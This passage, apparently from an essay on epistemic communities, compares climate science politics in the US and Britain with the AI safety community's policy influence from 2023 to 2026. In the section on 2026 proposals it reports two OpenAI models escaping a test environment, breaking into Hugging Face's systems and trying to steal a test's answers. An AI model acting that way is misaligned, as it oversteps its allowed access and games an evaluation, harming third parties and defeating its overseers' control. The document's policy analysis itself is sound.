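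Pew's figures on the cause of warming are lower partly because Pew also let people answer that there is no solid evidence of warming or that they were not sure, as NCSE's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* explains. The gap on federal action has been at least 51 points throughout the decade Pew has asked about it, according to Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026).

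Since 2001 the share of Democrats who blame human activity for climate change has risen by 18 points, and the share of Republicans who do has fallen by 24. Pollsters interview different people each year, so part of this change may come from voters who accepted the science leaving the Republican Party, which would widen the gap without anyone changing their mind.

### The Marshall Institute and industry money

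In their 2010 book *Merchants of Doubt*, the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway trace much of the doubt about climate science to a few physicists. Robert Jastrow, William Nierenberg and Frederick Seitz founded the Marshall Institute, which defended Reagan's missile defence programme. All three had distinguished careers, and Seitz had been president of the National Academy of Sciences and later advised the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds on its research funding. In 1989 the institute published a report that attributed most of the warming to the sun, and Nierenberg presented it to White House staff.

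In a June 1996 *Wall Street Journal* article, Seitz accused the IPCC of changing a chapter of its 1995 report after governments had accepted it. The chapter's lead author, Ben Santer, had revised it to answer comments from reviewers and from governments at the Madrid meeting, as the panel's rules required. The accusation still allowed opponents of the Kyoto talks to quote a former academy president.

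Oreskes and Conway argue that the physicists' main motive was political. They had spent the Cold War opposing communism and saw environmental regulation as a step towards government control of the economy. They resembled what Youde, writing about AIDS in South Africa, called a counter-epistemic community. But they fit Haas's definition of an epistemic community poorly, because none of them specialized in climate and they did not withdraw as the evidence against them grew.

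Companies spent much more. In 1989 oil, coal and car companies formed the Global Climate Coalition to oppose limits on emissions. Its scientific advisers wrote in a 1995 draft that the basic greenhouse effect "cannot be denied", but the coalition kept stressing uncertainty in public. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as ordinary citizens recognising uncertainties in climate science. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues later found that 63 to 83 per cent of Exxon's internal projections from 1977 to 2003 accurately predicted the warming that followed.

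These documents are strong evidence of what the companies intended but weaker evidence of what they achieved. In 2001, after more than a decade of this campaign, 52 per cent of Republicans still said humans were the main cause of warming. If the campaign had persuaded voters directly, the partisan gap should have opened sooner. The campaign more likely worked through politicians. In a 2002 memo, the Republican pollster Frank Luntz advised the party to keep "the lack of scientific certainty" at the centre of the debate. The institute and the companies had by then spent years preparing that argument.

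### Cues from party leaders

Most voters cannot check climate science for themselves and may rely on politicians they trust. According to Big Think's *Gallup Analysis*, Democrats grew more worried in Gallup's polls while Republicans stayed unconcerned. The sociologist Riley Dunlap thinks each group was following its party's leaders.

Al Gore was the best-known politician on climate change. He was Clinton's vice-president, helped to conclude the Kyoto talks and lost the 2000 presidential election to George W. Bush. His film *An Inconvenient Truth* came out in 2006, and the next year he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the IPCC, which linked the panel with a former Democratic candidate.

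The political scientists Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula examined decades of American news coverage to see which messages reached Republican voters. Statements on climate by Democratic politicians were common, while Republican statements denying the science were fairly rare. Republican voters' doubt about the science tended to rise after the Democratic messages, which suggests that they were partly reacting against the other party. Robert Brulle and colleagues studied polls from 2002 to 2010 and found that politicians' statements and the state of the economy affected public concern more than new scientific information did. Both studies rely on the order of events, so something else, such as a coming vote in Congress, could have influenced both the politicians and the public.

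An experiment on COVID-19 vaccines gives more direct evidence that a politician's endorsement can change views of a scientific question. In October 2020, according to *Endorsements vs. information*, Americans who read that Trump endorsed a vaccine became about 9 points less likely to say they would take it, and the effect differed by party. An endorsement by Anthony Fauci, a government doctor, raised intentions by 5.5 points, and the effect did not differ by party. When participants saw both endorsements, Fauci's cancelled out the effect of Trump's.

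### Cost and regulation

Cutting carbon dioxide emissions affects almost everyone who uses energy, so opponents of climate policy could find allies in both parties. In 1993 Clinton and Gore proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, which passed the House but failed in the Democratic-majority Senate. Cost explains that defeat and the 1997 vote well, but it explains the later split between the parties less well. Wind and solar power became far cheaper after 2010, and Republican states such as Texas and Iowa built many wind farms, yet the gap between the parties did not close. Companies put much of the factory investment that followed the 2022 law into Republican districts, but Republicans in Congress repealed many of the law's subsidies in 2025.

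Distrust of government may help to explain this. In a 2014 study, the psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay had people read a text proposing a remedy for climate change, then asked whether they accepted a scientific forecast of warming. Among Republicans, 22 per cent accepted the forecast when the text proposed government regulation, compared with 55 per cent when it proposed free-market technology. Democrats' answers hardly changed. The study suggests that some people reject a finding because they dislike the policy they expect to follow from it. Participants answered immediately after reading a single text, so the study does not show how long the effect lasts.

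Republicans have supported some environmental rules. All the Republican senators who voted on the Montreal Protocol in 1988 supported it, and Bush used cap and trade to reduce acid rain in 1990. But by 2009 most Republicans rejected cap and trade for carbon dioxide. The party had different leaders by then, and the penalty for disagreeing with them was heavier. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who proposed a carbon tax, lost his 2010 primary by a wide margin, although he had also angered conservatives by voting to rescue the banks.

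Trust in scientists has since divided along similar lines. *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* finds that general trust changed recently and surprisingly fast, falling among conservatives and rising among liberals. In January 2026, according to *Rebuilding GeoHealth*, 89 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans had confidence that scientists act in the public interest. This split grew mostly after the one over climate, so it is probably more a result of the climate dispute and similar ones than their cause.

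The cost of climate policy gave companies and politicians a reason to resist it, and the Marshall Institute and its allies gave them scientific-sounding arguments. Signals from leaders of both parties best explain why voters divided when they did. Climate scientists had little control over this, but they could decide how to speak in public.

### Experiments on scientists who take a position

John Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether a scientist loses credibility by supporting a policy. According to Jacobs, in *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, 1,235 Americans in a nationally representative online sample read a short biography of a fictional Dr Dave Wilson, described either as a climate scientist or as a television station's chief meteorologist. Each then read one of six Facebook posts by him:

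- a new finding, that carbon dioxide had passed 400 parts per million
- the finding with its risks and impacts
- the pros and cons of two policies
- a call for action without naming any
- support for limits on emissions from coal power plants
- support for building more nuclear power plants

Wilson's credibility fell only when he supported nuclear power, and Eos describes that fall as slight. General trust in climate scientists did not change significantly. Just over half of Americans opposed new nuclear plants at the time, so readers may have objected to the policy rather than to a scientist having an opinion.

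Each post had only about 200 readers, so the study could have missed a small loss of credibility. One of Kotcher's co-authors explains in The Conversation that it also did not test partisan statements. Conservatives rated Wilson lower regardless of what he wrote. Simon Donner, a climate scientist quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017), warned colleagues not to treat the result as "a green light" to say anything.

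Members of the same group (Beall, Myers and colleagues, 2017) then varied how controversial the proposed policy was in *Controversy matters*. They showed 2,453 adults a newspaper article by Dr Wilson on flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. On climate, he gained credibility when he proposed laws to warn the public, and his credibility did not change when he proposed regulation. On flu, he lost credibility when he proposed compulsory vaccination. The survey's rating scale had eight buttons but only seven labels, which may have made the results slightly less precise.

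Protest is riskier for scientists' credibility. Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism*, had participants compare two scientists, one of them an activist. In the first study the activist attended rallies and wrote to politicians. In the second the activist had been arrested for blocking trains, and participants also trusted that scientist's whole field slightly less. The side-by-side comparison probably made the contrast sharper than it would be in ordinary life. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, studied 2,856 Americans and found that a scientist who joined a protest was no less credible than one who only endorsed it. Their study did not include a scientist who neither joined nor endorsed the protest.

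Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested the effect of a scientific journal endorsing a candidate. *Nature* had endorsed Joe Biden in October 2020. In the summer of 2021, Zhang recruited 4,260 Americans and showed half of them a summary of the endorsement and the other half a text about the journal's new page design. The main analysis covered the 3,885 who preferred Biden or Trump.

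The table gives effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers vary. A fall of 0.85 would move someone from the middle of a typical group to about the bottom fifth.

| Action | Study | Effect on credibility or trust |
|---|---|---|
| Stating findings, or calling for action in general | Kotcher and colleagues | No significant difference among these posts |
| Supporting limits on coal plants | Kotcher and colleagues | No significant change |
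| Supporting new nuclear plants | Kotcher and colleagues | Slight fall |
| Proposing public warnings about climate change | Beall and colleagues | About +0.20 |
| Proposing climate regulation | Beall and colleagues | About 0 |
| Attending rallies and writing to politicians | Thürmer and colleagues | −0.15 (competence) |
| Arrest for blocking trains | Thürmer and colleagues | −0.63 (expertise), −0.54 (findings) |
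| A journal's endorsement of Biden | Zhang | −0.85 among Trump supporters, +0.11 among Biden supporters (how well informed *Nature* is) |

Trump supporters' trust in *Nature* as an unbiased source also fell, by 0.63, while their trust in American scientists in general fell by only 0.13 to 0.16. When Zhang offered participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants, about 23 per cent of Trump supporters who had read about the endorsement asked for one from *Nature*, compared with 37 per cent in the comparison group. The endorsement did not noticeably change participants' opinions of Biden or Trump.

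The evidence suggests that scientists can state findings and support most policies without losing much trust, but that endorsing a candidate loses trust among the other side's voters and persuades almost nobody. The conclusion about endorsements rests on one famous journal, one election and answers given minutes after reading. Zhang's experiment measured the effect of learning about the endorsement, but not how many people learned about it. The endorsement had no significant effect on whether Trump supporters believed a statement about the scientific consensus on climate change.

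None of these studies measured the response of legislators, whose votes decide climate policy. They also cannot explain how the climate split began, since scientific journals started endorsing presidential candidates long after the parties had divided. Avoiding every policy question has a drawback too, because it leaves officials to draw their own conclusions from the science. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* found that most people in most countries agreed that scientists should take a larger part in policymaking. Americans are more divided. In a survey cited by Thürmer and colleagues, 67 per cent of Democrats and 35 per cent of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active role in policy debates.

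### Rules that change with the president

Democratic presidents had too few Republican votes to pass climate laws or ratify treaties, so they relied on powers that their successors could use to weaken climate policy.

| Policy | Adopted | Reversed or weakened | Restored | Reversed again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris Agreement | Obama, 2016 | Trump, 2020 | Biden, 2021 | Trump, 2026 |
| Greenhouse gas limits for cars | Obama, 2010 | Trump, 2020 | Biden, 2021 | Trump, 2026 |
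| Greenhouse gas limits for power plants | Obama, 2015 | Trump, 2019 | Biden, 2024 | Trump, repeal proposed 2025 |

The car and power plant rules depended on a scientific judgement. In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that greenhouse gases count as air pollutants under the Clean Air Act and that the EPA had to decide whether they were dangerous. In December 2009 the agency concluded that they endanger public health and welfare, relying heavily on reports by the IPCC, the National Academies and American government scientists. This "endangerment finding" required the EPA to limit emissions from new vehicles, and it is probably the most direct effect the expert assessments have had on American law.

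The first Trump administration weakened the EPA's climate rules but left its endangerment finding in place. The second proposed to repeal the finding in 2025, citing a draft report by a small group of climate sceptics chosen by the energy secretary. That September the National Academies concluded that the evidence for the finding had only grown stronger. The EPA rescinded it in February 2026, along with the limits on greenhouse gas emissions from vehicles. The agency now relied mainly on a legal argument that the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicles to address global warming. It also argued that such limits would be futile because they would have little effect on world temperature.

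States, cities and environmental groups sued. The first case reached the federal appeals court in Washington on 18 February, according to *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update* (Menton, 2026), a post by a blogger who supports the repeal. On 29 July about 20 states and their allies asked the court to pause the case so that the EPA would have to redo its analysis. They said the agency had replaced the sceptics' report with new calculations that nobody had been able to comment on. By mid-August the court had still not set a timetable for the main arguments, a delay criticised in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Watts Up With That?, 2026).

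The judges' reasoning matters more than when they rule. If they rule only that the EPA handled the evidence badly, a future Democratic president could restore the finding. If the Supreme Court accepts the legal argument, only Congress could give the agency this power back, whatever the experts find. Law360's *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* describes the repeals as groundwork for abandoning climate regulation completely. Chemnick's *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback* (August 2026) reports that a case before the justices might be delaying the next step.

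Laws have not always outlasted regulations, as the fate of the Inflation Reduction Act shows. Support from both parties seems to matter more. The 2020 law on HFCs, which both parties supported, has outlasted most of the regulations.

### Britain's Climate Change Act

In Britain, by contrast, conservatives first heard the warning about global warming from their own leader. Margaret Thatcher, the Conservative prime minister, was among the first heads of government to give a major speech on it, in 1988. Twenty years later the Conservative opposition under David Cameron competed with the Labour government over who would back the stronger climate law. The House of Commons approved the Climate Change Act in October 2008 by 463 votes to 3.

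The Act set a legal target for 2050 and required governments to set five-year limits on emissions, called carbon budgets, about 12 years ahead. It also created the Climate Change Committee, whose independent experts recommend each budget and report to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers may reject the committee's advice on a budget but must explain why. This gives experts a formal role that does not depend on one minister's goodwill, much as the Montreal Protocol does for its panels.

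Governments of both parties worked under it, and a Conservative one raised the Act's target to net zero in 2019. British emissions are now about half their 1990 level. The law accounts for only part of the fall, since power companies had begun to replace coal with gas in the 1990s for commercial reasons.

The agreement has since broken down. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then the Conservative prime minister, delayed the ban on new petrol cars, citing the cost to families. In October 2025 his successor as party leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act. One reason for her promise was probably competition for voters with Reform UK, a party to the right of the Conservatives that was leading the polls and already opposed net zero. Theresa May, the Conservative who had set the net-zero target, called the promise a "catastrophic mistake".

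The Act therefore remains law under the Labour government elected in 2024, but the parties no longer agree on it. Conservative support lasted about 15 years, far longer than in the United States, and ended once emissions cuts began to affect household budgets.

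## The AI safety community's influence on policy so far

In 2023 Britain, which had given climate advisers a legal role in 2008, became the first country to set up a government institute for AI safety. Several others soon followed. Before 2023 the AI safety community had little contact with heads of government, so the evidence on its influence covers only about three years.

### Who belongs to the community

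Frazier (2024) argues in *The AI Safety Community Exists, But Its Impact Is Uncertain* that people belong to the AI safety community by sharing a concern, so it has no clear boundary. It includes computer scientists, lawyers, philosophers and employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Many joined through effective altruism, a movement that grew up around Oxford University. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good, and it later turned to threats to humanity's survival.

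In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied the community's culture through its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. In their account, a typical recruit joins a student group, reads books about superintelligence, takes a job at a technology company to reduce AI risk, and follows new research on the community's own forums. The same network therefore recruits people, shapes their careers and judges their work. According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes research standards for the field, Ahmed and colleagues found a heavy reliance on trust and reputation and a risk that members would all come to think alike.

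For years, AI safety funding came from a few donors. Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund spent heavily on the field in 2022, then collapsed with his cryptocurrency exchange that November. The main remaining donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The forum post *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023 and that investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. The field now depends less on one donor's fortunes, but some of its members work for the governments they advise, and others for investors who expect a return.

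The community's best-known academic critics work on AI ethics, the study of harms that AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions. They argue that worrying about unlikely catastrophes takes money and talent away from helping people whom AI is harming now. Some engineers reply that demands for justice are hard to turn into changes to a model. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* maps co-authorship across 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 83 per cent of collaborations stayed within one camp, and 5 per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two. The divide may be less sharp than this suggests, because the study sorted papers by keyword and classed 51 per cent of authors with at least two papers as mixed.

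### Whether it is an epistemic community

Of the four things Haas's definition requires members to share, the AI safety community most clearly shares values. Its members agree that preventing an AI catastrophe deserves far more effort than it gets.

Members of the AI safety community share only some causal beliefs. Most accept that training can leave a system with goals its developers did not intend, and that competition pushes companies to release systems before they can detect such goals. They disagree widely about how likely disaster is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders, expects any superintelligence built with current methods to kill everyone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small". In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, most of them outside the community, the median estimate of the chance of an outcome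 as bad as extinction was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question.

The community has made progress on tests of validity. Researchers try to provoke dangerous behaviour in a model and score what it can do, and other researchers can repeat many of these tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) records points on which researchers from many countries agree, and notes that some recent incidents were of kinds researchers had predicted for years. But much of the field's work has developed outside universities, and Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that the field may have lost some of academia's strengths as a result.

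Members of the community disagree most about policy. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public supported it. More than 50,000 people signed, including five Nobel laureates, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Amodei considers even a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Because the community includes both positions, it is a coalition, much like the arms control strategists of the 1960s. Its core, the researchers who test models for dangerous capabilities, comes closest to what Haas described.

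### Scarce talent as a source of power

*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield 2020) studied a wider group, everyone who works on AI or campaigns about its effects. It found that because AI researchers were hard to replace, their employers had to listen to them, a source of influence that Haas's theory leaves out. In 2018 about 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon AI contract, and two months later Google said it would not renew the contract. That year 50 researchers announced a boycott of KAIST, a South Korean university, over its work with an arms company, and KAIST soon promised not to work on autonomous weapons. A small British survey found that 16 per cent of people in AI had left a company over a product they thought harmful, compared with 5 per cent of all technology workers.

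Belfield warned that this power could fade if universities trained enough new researchers, or if the newcomers did not share the older ones' culture. Military work has since become a harder test of it. In 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let its models be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting such limits, but according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, their companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Automation may weaken the researchers further, because an employer whose models do more of the work has less to fear from people who refuse to do it. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that by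 June Anthropic's model, Claude, was already writing most of the code added to the company's codebase.

### From Bletchley to the institutes

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and governments faced a problem they did not understand. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking companies to pause training of the largest models for six months, but none did. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had met all three six days earlier, and on 7 June he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

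Delegates from 28 countries, including the United States and China, met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. In their declaration, they accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

Sunak also wanted Britain to lead in AI, and he had announced a £100 million taskforce on AI models in April, before the extinction statement. That ambition probably explains why he wanted a role, but it does not explain why the role became testing models for dangerous capabilities. He chose Ian Hogarth, an investor who had just published an essay warning of a race towards "God-like AI", to chair the taskforce, and Hogarth recruited safety researchers from leading companies. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, and the United States announced its own institute in the same week.

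*Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) credits the community with the spread of the institutes and the summits that followed. It attributes this success to tests that produce numbers and to proposals that officials can add to existing rules. Both match conditions on Cross's list.

The community also placed its own people in government. Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method of training models on human feedback, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024. The Horizon Institute for Public Service used money from Open Philanthropy to pay for fellows to work in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics objected that one foundation was paying for advice on rules that would affect Anthropic, in which the foundation's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had invested.

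| Body | Began | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| British AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and took bias and free speech out of its remit |
| US AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with a focus on security tests and foreign models |
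| International AI Safety Report | Commissioned at Bletchley; first full edition January 2025 | The United States did not endorse the second edition in February 2026 |
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | August 2025 | The United States voted against the appointment of its 40 members in February 2026 |

The two institutes' new names marked a loss of standing for the safety community, as did the change in the summits' titles from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris in 2025 and "Impact" in New Delhi in 2026. In Paris the American vice-president, JD Vance, dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Yet the changes hurt bias researchers more than they hurt the safety community, because both institutes kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

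The British institute has served three prime ministers from two parties. In November 2026 it told Andy Burnham, the current prime minister, that existing safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But no statute protects the institute, so a later government could close it.

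Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, chairs the International AI Safety Report. About 30 governments nominated advisers to it, but its authors decide what it contains, and government delegates cannot strike out sentences as they can in the climate panel. Members of the UN panel also serve as individuals, and they may not prescribe policy. Both groups have the independence that Haas recommends. However, governments have not committed themselves to the findings of either, and the United States, which has most of the leading AI companies, has distanced itself from both.

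### Party politics

In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. The Republican platform of July 2024 promised to repeal it, and Trump did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

AI safety has drawn support from some Republicans as well as Democrats. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. That autumn Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed mandatory federal testing of advanced models. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and Susan Rice, Obama's former national security adviser, both signed the call to prohibit superintelligence.

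The sharpest attack has come from David Sacks, a venture investor and adviser to Trump. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to achieve "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to suit the company and burden its rivals. He repeated the charge against Amodei's proposals in late 2026. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine *National Review*, Terry (2026) reports that those proposals met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

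Some critics who favour regulation also distrust Amodei's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks why the industry should police itself, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. This is a reasonable warning about who writes the rules, but a weak account of the laws passed so far. The main duties in California and New York fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, a group that includes Anthropic but not start-ups. Much of the industry's money has also gone to opponents of regulation.

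In August 2025 the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million in commitments to support candidates who oppose strict AI rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress who had sponsored New York's AI safety law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates of both parties who favour safeguards. A community whose allies fund campaigns will find it harder to present itself as a neutral source of advice, whichever party they support.

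Voters have not divided along these lines. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50 per cent of Republicans and 51 per cent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. An AP-NORC poll published in October 2026 found that 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast. By comparison, Gallup finds a 62-point gap between the parties on whether humans are the main cause of global warming. But general unease about AI is a weak guide to views on any particular law, and much of it concerns jobs or misinformation.

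### What is in statute

The next administration revoked the executive order. Since then, three states have passed their own laws, which a president cannot revoke by order.

| Law | Signed | In force | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
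| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

A safety framework is a company's written plan for testing its models and for what it will do if they prove dangerous. The idea began in the AI safety community. In 2023 the evaluation group now called METR proposed that companies commit in advance to stronger safeguards when their models reached set levels of capability, and Anthropic adopted such a policy that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish similar plans. California then made publication compulsory through SB 53, which also defines catastrophic risk in the community's terms, as the risk of an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause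 over $1 billion in damage.

Officials therefore adopted a specific proposal, which is strong evidence of expert influence, but they did so after the largest companies had accepted it. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have exposed developers to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, supported it, while OpenAI, Meta and several Democrats in Congress opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and appointed a panel of academics, one of whom had opposed the bill. Their report recommended disclosure, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, followed much of it. Experts supplied most of the law's contents, but the companies' resistance determined how strict it could be.

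The laws are harder to reverse than an order, but Congress could override them, and in December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. With Democrats about to take control of both houses, Parekh (2026), in the analyst's newsletter *AI*, expects a debate over whether federal rules should be a minimum that states may exceed. All three states have Democratic governors, and the laws' chief sponsors are all Democrats.

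Those sponsors do not think their laws are enough. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, September 2026) called on the leading companies to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development that outsiders could verify. The sponsors expected the technology to move faster than governments could.

### The proposals of 2026

The sponsors were responding partly to events in July. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that two of its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally",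 and that OpenAI paused its own training.

A week later, employees of the leading companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures within a day and 1,324 by early August. The signatories warned that AI systems might soon design their successors faster than people could understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for slowing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. According to Nolan, they appealed to Washington because a company that stopped alone would lose ground to less cautious rivals.

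The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, so employees were not defying their managers as they had in the Project Maven letter. The letter therefore provides little evidence about the bargaining power Belfield describes. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the signatories disagree with one another, despite having signed the same letter. Earlier that month, other technology companies had signed a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic had not signed it.

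The White House answered with a voluntary accord on "super intelligence", which Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The Axios reporter Zachary Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord gives the companies' practices official backing but gives outside experts no power over a company that ignores them.

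Amodei had called in September for a slower pace, and Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. In November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a federal law with five parts:

- companies would have to assess the risks of their models
- outsiders would test and audit them
- independent evaluators would work inside the companies, with access like that of employees
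- a "speed limit" would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help to build the next one
- the government could block dangerous training and govern the pace of the most advanced development

According to Parekh, Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of the speed limit to itself. A wait would give evaluators time to find problems in one model before it shaped another. The British institute's warning about its own methods gives some reason to doubt that evaluators could find those problems within 60 days.

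Britain is seeking an agreement on AI among governments. It takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and has presented itself as an honest broker, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out a "Manchester Compact" under which people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would quickly disclose risks and incidents, independent experts could check how companies manage those risks, and AI would be kept from bad actors. Burnham has also offered other countries the help of the AI Security Institute, which will publish draft international standards. Experts have drafted the terms before the negotiation begins, which researchers on epistemic communities consider the best time to have influence. No other government has yet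 agreed to be bound by these terms.

### Kalish's argument about great-power rivalry

Kalish (2025), in *Existential Risk*, asks why the AI safety community failed to gain lasting influence in the United States or China between 2015 and 2024. He thinks it had many of the attributes of an epistemic community, so he looks for the cause in relations between states. In the United States, he argues, early openness to regulation under Biden gave way to political fragmentation, pressure to deregulate and a strategic wish to deploy AI quickly. In China, the state supported ethical principles and gave experts official roles, but it put ideological conformity and national security first. He concludes that governments can set aside even a strong community when its aims conflict with their ideas of power and competition.

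The first year after Kalish's study ended went much as he would expect. Trump revoked Biden's order, his officials renamed the American institute, and in July 2025 the White House published an AI plan called "Winning the Race". But the timing suggests a cause other than rivalry with China. Biden was also competing with China, and restricted its access to advanced chips a year before he signed the order. The rivalry changed little in January 2025, when the party in power changed. Kalish mentions deregulation and fragmentation, but events since 2024 suggest that they deserve more weight than he gives them. They also explain Newsom's veto and the companies' role in weakening California's law better than rivalry does.

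The summer of 2026 fits his argument less well. Nolan reports that the Trump administration spent about two months restricting the most advanced American models. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials judged its capabilities too similar to those of Anthropic's models. A government that cared only about winning would be unlikely to have held back its own companies' best products. These restrictions began before the employees' letter, so the letter cannot have caused them.

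Officials had come to share the community's worry that a model could be too dangerous to release freely, and the institutes were created to test for dangerous capabilities. But officials acted on grounds of national security, with few published rules and little transparency. Kalish could fairly answer that the state adopted the community's concern but kept control of the decision.

The United States and China have cooperated on some AI risks despite their rivalry. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, described catastrophic risk as the most prominent subject of AI diplomacy between the two countries, but thought the American focus on it was counterproductive because it let China offer other nations a more positive vision. In November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Trump administration has since set up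 a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) also argues for joint risk assessment. These are modest steps that require neither country to give up any capability.

Rivalry also limits what members of the community propose. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants to keep export controls on China while seeking its cooperation on safety. Some of the most influential experts now use competition to justify their own positions, whereas Kalish treats it as an outside pressure on experts.

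The community's international contacts had a visible effect in China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the China AI Safety and Development Association, the country's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes, to a small group of scientists who became concerned about AI safety in the late 2010s. The extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, in which leading Chinese researchers took part, made safety a respectable subject for policy. After Britain and the United States created their institutes, well-connected Chinese experts built a body that could take part in international discussions. Haas expects ideas to spread between governments in this way. The Chinese state still ranks safety below economic growth, however, which supports Kalish's main point about China.

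## What the past cases have in common and where they differ

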